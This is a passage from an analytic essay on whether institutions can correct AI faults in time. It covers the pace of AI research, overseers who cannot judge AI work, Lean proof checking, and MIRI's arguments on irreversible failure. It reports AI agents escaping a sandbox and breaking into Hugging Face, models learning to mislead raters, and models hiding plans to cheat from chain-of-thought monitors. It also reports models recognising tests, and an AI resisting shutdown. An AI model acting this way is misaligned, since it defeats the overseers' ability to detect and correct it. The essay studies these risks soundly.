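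The estimate depends a good deal on how the scores are analysed. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR says the drop to 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would have exaggerated the rise, or that other companies tuned their models more closely to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reasons METR gave for a possible overestimate: the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

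Anthropic's August statement and METR's November finding can both be right because they measure slightly different things. METR had data on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and these newer models raised the estimate. Anthropic's own figure was at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR also compared the recent pace with the average over 19 months, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, so a pace that is double METR's baseline may be less than double Anthropic's.

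On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Mythos 5.2 that the model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it told prospective investors that the company had met it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner also found that on 2 November Anthropic had added an admission to its prospectus that, in the past, it had not identified a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

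That admission matters because the correction cycle starts with noticing. Test scores reflect how fast research was moving when a company built the models, so by the time the trend is clear, the next models are already in training. METR's review had the same difficulty. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed two of the unreleased models while METR was examining the company.

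Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help rivals go faster. This is a reasonable worry, but because of the redactions, a legislator who wants to know how quickly D is falling has to trust a small team that saw the evidence.

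### Is the loop sustaining itself?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted.

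Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capability grows through better software and more computing power for training. If computing power contributes half as much growth as software does, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. If the two contribute equally, it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three. In the model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. A year of faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

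In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate, saying the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain does not carry over to the whole company. In a review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions, and counting missing answers as negative.

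A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reach while some of the work stays slow. In the discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, one reader pointed out that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI doesn't speed up that work, even instant coding can only double their output. By the same logic, a tenfold gain requires AI to speed up at least nine-tenths of the work. This may be why some people at METR doubt large estimates, though AI may also now help with much more than code.

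The evidence so far suggests that people still have to keep the loop of AI improving AI going. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers. If AI only assists, doubling its capability does not double the speed of research, unlike in the imaginary company.

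Cotra's argument also implies that even the present pace is hard to maintain. The number of human researchers grows at about the old rate while ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help more every month just to keep progress at twice its former speed. METR saw no sign of limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information. Progress in a year when Anthropic's budget was growing also doesn't show what r would be with a fixed stock of chips.

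Even a single lasting increase in the speed of AI progress would be serious for institutions. Suppose time horizons doubled every four months at the earlier pace and their growth sped up in proportion. A twofold acceleration would cut the doubling time to two months, and time horizons would grow 64-fold between yearly audits instead of eightfold. At the ends of METR's range for the acceleration, 1.3-fold and threefold, they would grow about 15-fold or 500-fold. Auditors would need quite different methods for those two cases, and current evidence cannot rule out either.

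### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that society will have decades to adapt even if AI research speeds up enormously. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe four stages, each with its own speed limits. Researchers invent new methods, developers turn the methods into products (which the essay calls innovation), people and firms adopt the products, and adoption spreads through the economy.

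The limits are strictest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they will be used. For example, a tool from the health software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis accurately in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

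Practice in the real world takes time too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing millions of games against itself within hours. Self-driving cars also improved by collecting data as they drove, but this took more than two decades because the early versions were too dangerous to release on public roads. Organisations also have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, and the benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

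Their adoption figures date from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has almost certainly grown since. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But revenue is a rough guide to adoption, because a few software firms spending heavily on AI agents would raise it a great deal without changing how hospitals or courts work.

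If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, premise 2 is much weaker for harms that arrive through products. A medical regulator does not have to move as fast as AI research if it can refuse to approve untested devices. Its correction time then helps determine how quickly the technology spreads.

Their doubts about benchmarks also apply to METR's results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this is weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam rewards recalling knowledge and lawyers spend much of their time on work with no single correct answer. An index of well-specified tasks has the same weakness. Anthropic's models might improve twice as fast on it while improving more slowly at anything that requires judgement. This is a good objection to broad claims about takeoff, but it applies less to tasks such as finding flaws in software, where an attack either works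 or fails.

### Harm that does not wait for adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the argument about slow economic change but thinks it underrates the dangers of AI. In a 2026 reply, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They say their case on misuse depends instead on whether new capabilities help defenders as much as attackers, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

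They draw on the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools too, often with better access to the systems at risk, and security improved. For biological weapons, they recommend guarding the steps after someone obtains information, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They oppose relying on restricting powerful models, because openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

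This kind of resilience depends heavily on institutions. Governments have to fund it and coordinate agencies, schools and hospitals, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the United States is bad at this. They also accept that attackers have had a large advantage over defenders in the past, as when teenagers brought down major websites in the internet's early days. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, legislators who take years to strengthen defences will act too late. The reply shifts the problem of correction time from the laws that govern AI companies to the laws that protect everyone else.

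Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay holds that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The Hugging Face incident is a direct counterexample, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running hundreds of agents in a badly sealed environment is a kind of deployment, which ordinary security rules could cover. That seems right, but it means slow adoption would not provide the extra time it was supposed to.

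AI companies also face few of the limits that slow adoption elsewhere. Their researchers already work in software and can run many experiments in parallel, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, whereas a failure in medicine can kill a patient. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own distinction, AI research is closer to AlphaZero's games than to self-driving cars, though experiments still need scarce chips and good research ideas are hard to check. Rodriguez adds that as new models arrive sooner, a company has less time to verify each model before that model starts helping to build the next.

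### Forecasts and what would count against them

Cotra gives one of the shortest timelines, writing in her essay that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggested that, if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, though they stress that this is their median expectation and not a certainty.

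Recent forecasts of how much AI would speed up progress were too low. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This is a reason to take the faster scenarios more seriously, but extrapolating from a single year of faster growth is still unreliable because it assumes that r is high enough to keep the loop accelerating, which is disputed.

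A fast takeoff would look less likely if the index for Anthropic's models returned to its earlier rate of growth over the next few releases, or if the share of research that Claude leads stalled well short of 100%. The clearest evidence would come if a company's computing power stopped growing. If progress then slowed even though AI systems were doing most of the research, r would probably be below the threshold. Gains confined to easily checked tasks would also count against a fast takeoff, because research requires judgement about which ideas to pursue.

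Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Their view would be hard to defend if hospitals, courts and banks began handing important decisions to new models within months of release, or if AI quickly took over a large share of working hours. More incidents like the one at Hugging Face would count against their claim about where risks arise, even if adoption elsewhere stayed slow.

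The two sides mostly look at different places, so both could be right. AI companies might double their pace again while most hospitals still use old statistical models. Institutions would then have years to prepare for AI in medicine but perhaps months to deal with developments inside the companies. Slow adoption would also make it harder for institutions to learn about the newest systems, since regulators, courts and journalists usually discover faults through users' complaints.

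## When people cannot judge what an AI system has done

Users' complaints help only if users can tell that something has gone wrong. Premise 3 is that with superhuman systems they may not be able to, and that the auditors and regulators who act on complaints may do no better. People can be outmatched in four ways:

1. They cannot produce the work themselves.
2. They cannot check it.
3. They can check it only long afterwards.
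4. They cannot tell which expert or AI checker to trust.

People do not need to be able to produce a piece of work to correct it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors was very hard, but anyone with a pencil can check them by multiplying. If an AI system factored a number that no person could, people could check its answer the same way, without having to trust the system.

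Whether someone can check a piece of work often depends on their expertise. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems that specialists had set as a test of AI proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Only a few specialists can check them, and there might be none who can check the work of a superhuman system.

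When people can check an AI system's actions only long afterwards, the wait adds to the time it takes to correct problems. If a harm takes 20 years to appear, an institution that can tolerate fourfold growth in capability before it corrects a problem keeps pace only if capability doubles at most once a decade.

Trust matters because people who cannot check something usually ask someone who can. A patient who cannot read a scan relies on a radiologist, and on the hospital to have hired a competent one. This mostly works because the hospital can compare what the radiologist said with whether patients later recover or get worse. If nobody involved can compare an adviser's claims with anything, choosing between advisers is guesswork.

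### Where trial and error breaks down

John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) is about a loop much like the correction cycle, in which engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and try again until it works. Wentworth argues that if this is enough to align AI, people will probably survive advanced AI, so anyone trying to reduce the risk should concentrate on cases where the loop fails. His readers already knew of two causes of failure, a fast takeoff and a system that behaves well to deceive the people watching it. Most of the essay is about causes that require neither.

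One difficulty is that people reward the hiding of problems. For example, a software executive pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages reach a dashboard, so the developers stop making the software report its errors. The dashboard improves, but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The training removes faults that raters see and favours faults that they miss. The model does not need to be clever or intend anything for this to happen, so the argument applies to weak systems too.

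Experiments support at least part of this. In 2017, OpenAI used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading and programming questions. Training on human feedback made the models more convincing but not more accurate, and evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming ones. The evaluators were hurried and the models were older, so these results are weak evidence about careful audits of current models.

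People can also misjudge an AI's work because nobody asks the right question. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The generator works as advertised, and the homeowner puts the plans online. The homeowner never thought to ask whether people could easily turn it into a bomb, though the AI would have said yes. Testing can reveal a missed question only if the problem appears during the tests, and this one would not.

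Wentworth uses the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder to argue that people can't rely on an AI to suggest the questions. The lord sees someone run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone, which looks odd but no more dangerous than a shaman's ceremony. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode. Another says that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to choose between them, and hearing them argue would not teach him enough. This directly challenges debate, a method of scalable oversight discussed in a later section.

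The lord could also make the powder himself, but Wentworth points out that he would then be handling explosives on the instructions of an adviser who may not be friendly. This part of the example seems weak, because the lord could test a pinch of powder fairly safely with a long taper. It is much harder to check claims that cannot be tested on a small scale, such as a prediction of what a new system will do once millions of people depend on it.

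Wentworth gives leaded petrol as an example of checking that comes late. It made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of ordinary length would have revealed what decades of use did to people's intelligence and aggression. One reader objected that its makers knew lead was harmful and sold it for profit. This is a good objection, and it makes leaded petrol a better example of institutions failing to act on what some people already knew than of people being unable to judge. OpenAI failed in the same way before the Hugging Face attack. Drivers began buying leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the United Nations Environment Programme announced the end of its use in cars only in 2021.

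Hiring experts does not necessarily help, because people have to choose the experts. Wentworth notes that people who know little about software engineering struggle to tell good engineers from bad ones, and that engineers who know this often forget they are in the same position in other fields. The wrong expert will not be replaced if nobody can see that the choice was a mistake.

Wentworth takes the argument he considers most fundamental from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error works less well for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast in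 other cases, such as between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime.

As systems get better at raising a measured quantity, it becomes a worse guide to what people wanted. A police force can reduce complaints by suppressing them, and advisers can persuade an investor that the money is doing good whether or not it is. For a while, people notice these problems and improve the measures. Christiano expects that improving them will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning and will itself depend on trial and error with easily measured goals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

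This is awkward for process theorists, many of whom expect people to discover what they want by using systems and adjusting them. LaCroix's example of predictive policing already shows a mild form of the problem, since the software counts arrests but the public wants less crime. People noticed this mismatch, however, and Christiano's argument depends on such discoveries becoming rarer.

### Replies to Wentworth

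One commenter on the essay called its reasoning a false dichotomy. The commenter argued that Wentworth treats the trial-and-error loop as either working or failing, but human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it might help a good deal unless alignment turns out to be very hard. Wentworth replied that ordinary business already supplies this kind of correction, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs without help from alignment researchers. He thought a little more of it would rarely decide the outcome, and he put the probability that trial and error alone fails to align artificial general intelligence close to 1.

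The critic replied that Christiano, whose argument the essay relies on heavily, is far less confident than that. The critic seems to have the stronger argument. The essay gives good reasons to expect some faults to escape notice, but it does not estimate how many or how serious they would be, which it would need to do to justify a probability near 1.

Another reader argued that societies already limit the damage from hidden problems by letting organisations fail. A company that hides too many faults loses customers, a government that does so loses an election, and the people in them move to healthier organisations. Wentworth had partly anticipated this in the essay, writing that hidden problems haven't killed everyone only because killing everyone was hard with twentieth-century technology. Others doubted that a single AI system would contain rival interests, as a company does. The reader's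 argument is strong where the rest of society can recover from one organisation's failure, which premise 4 disputes.

A third objection is that most technical progress comes from trial and error, so methods without it have a poor record. Researchers can also often make an untestable problem testable. Wentworth agreed that making hidden things visible is one of the main approaches, and said this is why interpretability research, which examines models' internal workings, is valuable.

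None of Wentworth's arguments requires a fast takeoff, though slower change weakens some of them. Training that rewards hiding faults does so however fast AI progresses, and slower progress doesn't make people ask a question they have overlooked. Christiano's account describes gradual change. But the lord would benefit from having 30 years to learn chemistry, and people choosing between advisers would benefit from time to see whose earlier claims held up. A slow takeoff would help most with harms like those of leaded petrol, but only if it lasted several decades.

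### Proofs that people can trust without understanding

Mathematics offers a partial solution. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by a model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took on average as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. Few people can read even a handful of the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own speciality. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of these had a machine-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

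Mathematicians had the problem of uncheckable proofs before AI. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that the referees could not certify the whole proof after years of review, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. Many mathematicians now write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

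Lean checks a proof with its kernel, a small piece of conventional software that tests each step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. A kernel that works correctly rejects a bad step no matter how complicated or untrustworthy the AI that found the proof is.

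In November, a proof checker allowed people to accept a proof that none of them could read. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who used the company's Claude model, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the result.

Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts have no such protection. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, 300 of the 719 manuscripts (42%) have Lean versions of their main results. The share is lower when counted by problem, at 127 of 372 (34%), according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

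OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Errors could spread to more manuscripts in the same way, because some depend on others. For example, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that the claimed solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

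Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs OpenAI published to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the manuscripts without Lean versions. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified ones first. OpenAI had been more careful with an earlier, much smaller batch. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it says it helped formalise the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness.

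Asking another AI does not settle the matter. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, to assess one of the headline results. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), its output described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite or circulate without a full expert audit. One query is weak evidence against the proof. But one OpenAI model had produced the proof and another had rejected it, and a reader who can't follow the mathematics can't tell which was right.

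OpenAI took a different approach with its claimed proof about Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of physics. It announced the result on 26 October but has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists checks it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Keeping the proof private limits the spread of any error, but meanwhile everyone else has to trust the committee and the company that appointed it.

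### What the machine leaves to people

Lean guarantees only that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's release. This check can take little work. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. The proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so an expert can check what it means without reading the proof.

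A written proof and its Lean version can also differ. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean version and found that the two proofs do not correspond. When an AI translates a written proof, it may alter the argument to get code that Lean accepts. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also show that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case and does not show how often AI translates ordinary papers correctly.

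Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but a mathematician who learns the method from the paper learns an argument that no machine has checked.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have objected to this kind of verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" because they think so many dense manuscripts will exhaust people's limited attention. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

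Both objections are reasonable if the aim is to understand mathematics, but some steps in correcting an AI system require less understanding. An auditor who only wants to know whether a claim is true can use a check that doesn't explain why, as long as it tests the right claim. But once the auditor finds that a system is faulty, they have to find the cause, and a checker that only accepts or rejects proofs is little help with that.

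### Which other claims could have a checker

A checker like Lean needs a precise statement of the claim and a complete written description of what the claim is about. It also has to be simpler than the system that produced the work, or people will find the checker just as hard to trust. Chips and software come closest to meeting these conditions. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, companies hope to guarantee that chips and the software in aircraft, nuclear plants and cloud services will behave as specified. The table gives other cases.

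| Claim | What a machine could check | What people would still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program never shows one customer's data to another | Whether the code obeys an exact version of this rule | Whether the rule covers every way that data can leak |
| A bridge will carry its traffic | Whether the design is strong enough for the stated loads and materials | Whether the real steel, soil and traffic match them |
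| A benefits law treats similar people alike | Whether two applicants with the same listed facts could get different decisions | Which facts should count |
| A carbon tax will cut emissions by a fifth | The arithmetic of the forecast | How households and firms will respond |
| An AI system will not deceive its users | Very little at present | What counts as deception, and whether the system would ever do it |

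Claims further down the table depend more on things nobody can write down completely. A government can judge the carbon tax only by waiting for emissions data and estimating what would have happened without it, so a superhuman policy adviser could be wrong for years before anyone knew.

Some AI safety claims are about ordinary software, so a checker could help with them. For example, engineers might prove that a sandbox permits only certain connections. But OpenAI's agents escaped in July through flaws in Artifactory, and a proof that assumed Artifactory worked properly could have been valid and still not stopped them.

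Claims about the model itself are much harder to prove. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, such as that a network would give a certain warning in a certain range of situations. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons, vastly fewer than the largest language models have. More computing power would not be enough to prove that a model is honest, because nobody has a precise statement of honesty to prove. Similarly, a proof that Wentworth's generator produces the promised power would be correct but would not cover the bomb, because nobody would have asked about it.

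### Models that recognise tests

Where proof is impossible, developers test a model's behaviour and read what it writes as it works. Both kinds of evidence have become harder to interpret.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. For example, in the system card published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had examined early versions and found no significant evidence of serious misalignment. But the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without a lot more work.

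A model that recognises a test may behave just as well in real use, but the test no longer shows that it will. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. This suggests that a good result can be partly due to the model recognising the test.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and overseers can search it for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several competing AI companies and elsewhere called this a promising but fragile opportunity. The written reasoning was already incomplete in the models that Chen, Benton and colleagues tested for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave the models hints to the answers of test questions.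 When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

Training can make this worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Most developers therefore try not to grade a model's reasoning during training, but it can happen by accident. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to its grading software in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and that the same error had affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic was uncertain how much this had changed the models' reasoning. It also found signs inside Mythos Preview that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, so counting its written remarks would underestimate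 how often it recognised tests.

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that overseers who read a model's written reasoning detected misbehaviour much better than those who saw only its actions and answers. They did not find that reinforcement learning at the scale used then had made the reasoning much less informative. But people may be unable to determine a system's motives even from plentiful reasoning, as the conflicting reports on the Hugging Face attack suggest.

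Because AI systems may recognise tests, process theorists sensibly propose relying less on tests and more on monitoring systems as they do real work, which doesn't have to be made to look convincing. But this monitoring finds a fault only after the system has begun to act on it, so it protects people only from faults they can recognise while there is still time to undo the effects.

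## Errors that cannot be corrected afterwards

Premise 4 is that some errors cannot be corrected once they have happened. Whether an error can be corrected depends on what people can still do after it.

An error is reversible if people can undo it and end up roughly where they were. When Hugging Face replaced two stolen credentials in July, the stolen copies became useless. An error is partly reversible if people can stop it but cannot repair all the harm. Governments could ban leaded petrol, but they could not restore the health of people who had grown up breathing its fumes. For premise 4, an error is irreversible if it takes away people's means of correcting it. By this definition, a fatal plane crash is still partly reversible, because investigators can find the cause and engineers can build the next plane differently. Human extinction is irreversible because nobody would be left to correct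 the error.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a less sudden example in the first essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* In what he calls a loss of control, AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and become the dominant actors on the planet. Many AIs with different aims could compete with one another and still end up with all the power between them, without a coordinated coup. Humans came to dominate other species in much the same way, without any group of humans planning it.

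Carlsmith arranges these scenarios by how much power people had already handed over to AIs. They range from an AI escaping a secure laboratory where nobody was using it for anything to AIs misbehaving when they already run the companies, courts and armies. A fault that is reversible one year can therefore be irreversible a few years later, even if the AI is no more capable, because people have come to depend on it.

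### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the best-known argument that AI will lead to an irreversible error. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which he wrote, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities like those of people. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Developers are likely to build AI far more capable than people.
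2. If a system that capable is misaligned, it kills everyone, so nobody learns from the failure.
3. Developers cannot escape the problem by building only weak systems, because others will soon build strong ones.
4. They must therefore align a dangerous system using what they learned from safe ones.
5. Some problems appear for the first time, or return, only in dangerous systems.

Conclusion: the first attempt to run a dangerous system has to succeed, and with present methods it almost certainly won't.

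Yudkowsky calls this attempt the "first critical try". To support premise 1, he points to AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of training. He sees no reason for human ability to be a limit in other domains either.

For premise 2 he imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays someone to mix the proteins into the beginnings of a microscopic factory. The argument needs only one route that works, and even if this one is far-fetched, as many readers will think, an AI better than people at biology or hacking might find one that nobody has thought of. The step from "could kill everyone" to "would" is harder to defend, since it depends on the AI having goals that people stand in the way of.

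Premise 3 is partly about politics. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. A cautious developer would then have to use its AI to stop the others, and he thinks no AI weak enough to be safe could do that. If governments could restrain the others, developers could stay with weak systems for longer.

Yudkowsky's standard for success is low. He would accept an AGI that did something very useful and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also expects that people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

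Yudkowsky claims that people cannot repeat the decisive attempt, but he also writes that developers "can gather all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. That information helps only if it still applies to strong systems, so his pessimism depends on premise 5.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why dangerous problems might not appear in weaker models. An AI has little to gain from deceiving its developers until it is capable enough to understand them and succeed. Developers also cannot see what an AI would do with a real chance to replace them until it has one. They could try to produce such problems early, in weaker models, and practise on them. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they predicted every dangerous problem, produced each one, and found solutions that still worked later, but he doubts that they would manage all three.

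### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives a reason to expect the lessons to stop applying. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that at some point an AI will begin to do well far outside the situations it was trained in, but its good behaviour will not extend as far. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

Soares thinks capability spreads easily because many tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. A child who learns to add apples can also add coins, since the arithmetic is the same. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards what people want. An AI can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal, so learning to reason better does not correct a goal that is slightly wrong. Better reasoning may even undo the AI's training, because a system that plans well will notice that it cannot achieve much after someone has switched it off.

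Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games. It learns to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities spread to fields like biology and psychology. What it learned about judging situations accurately carries over to those fields, but its willingness to be removed does not.

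The main evidence for this is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that purpose at the time. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and instead invented condoms. They also reached the Moon, although natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers, so their abilities extended far beyond the goal that had shaped them.

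This is a single case, and the analogy is imperfect because developers, unlike natural selection, can to some extent inspect their results and foresee the problem. Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance. Developers also begin with a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that such models understand human values fairly well before any further training. Soares would answer that understanding what people value is different from caring about it, and he said in advance that he would not count correct answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy.

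Some researchers hold the opposite view, that alignment generalizes further than capability. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. People can correct goals that begin to drift if they keep checking the AI's work, but not if it works and learns alone for long periods. The review's conclusion is still mostly pessimistic.

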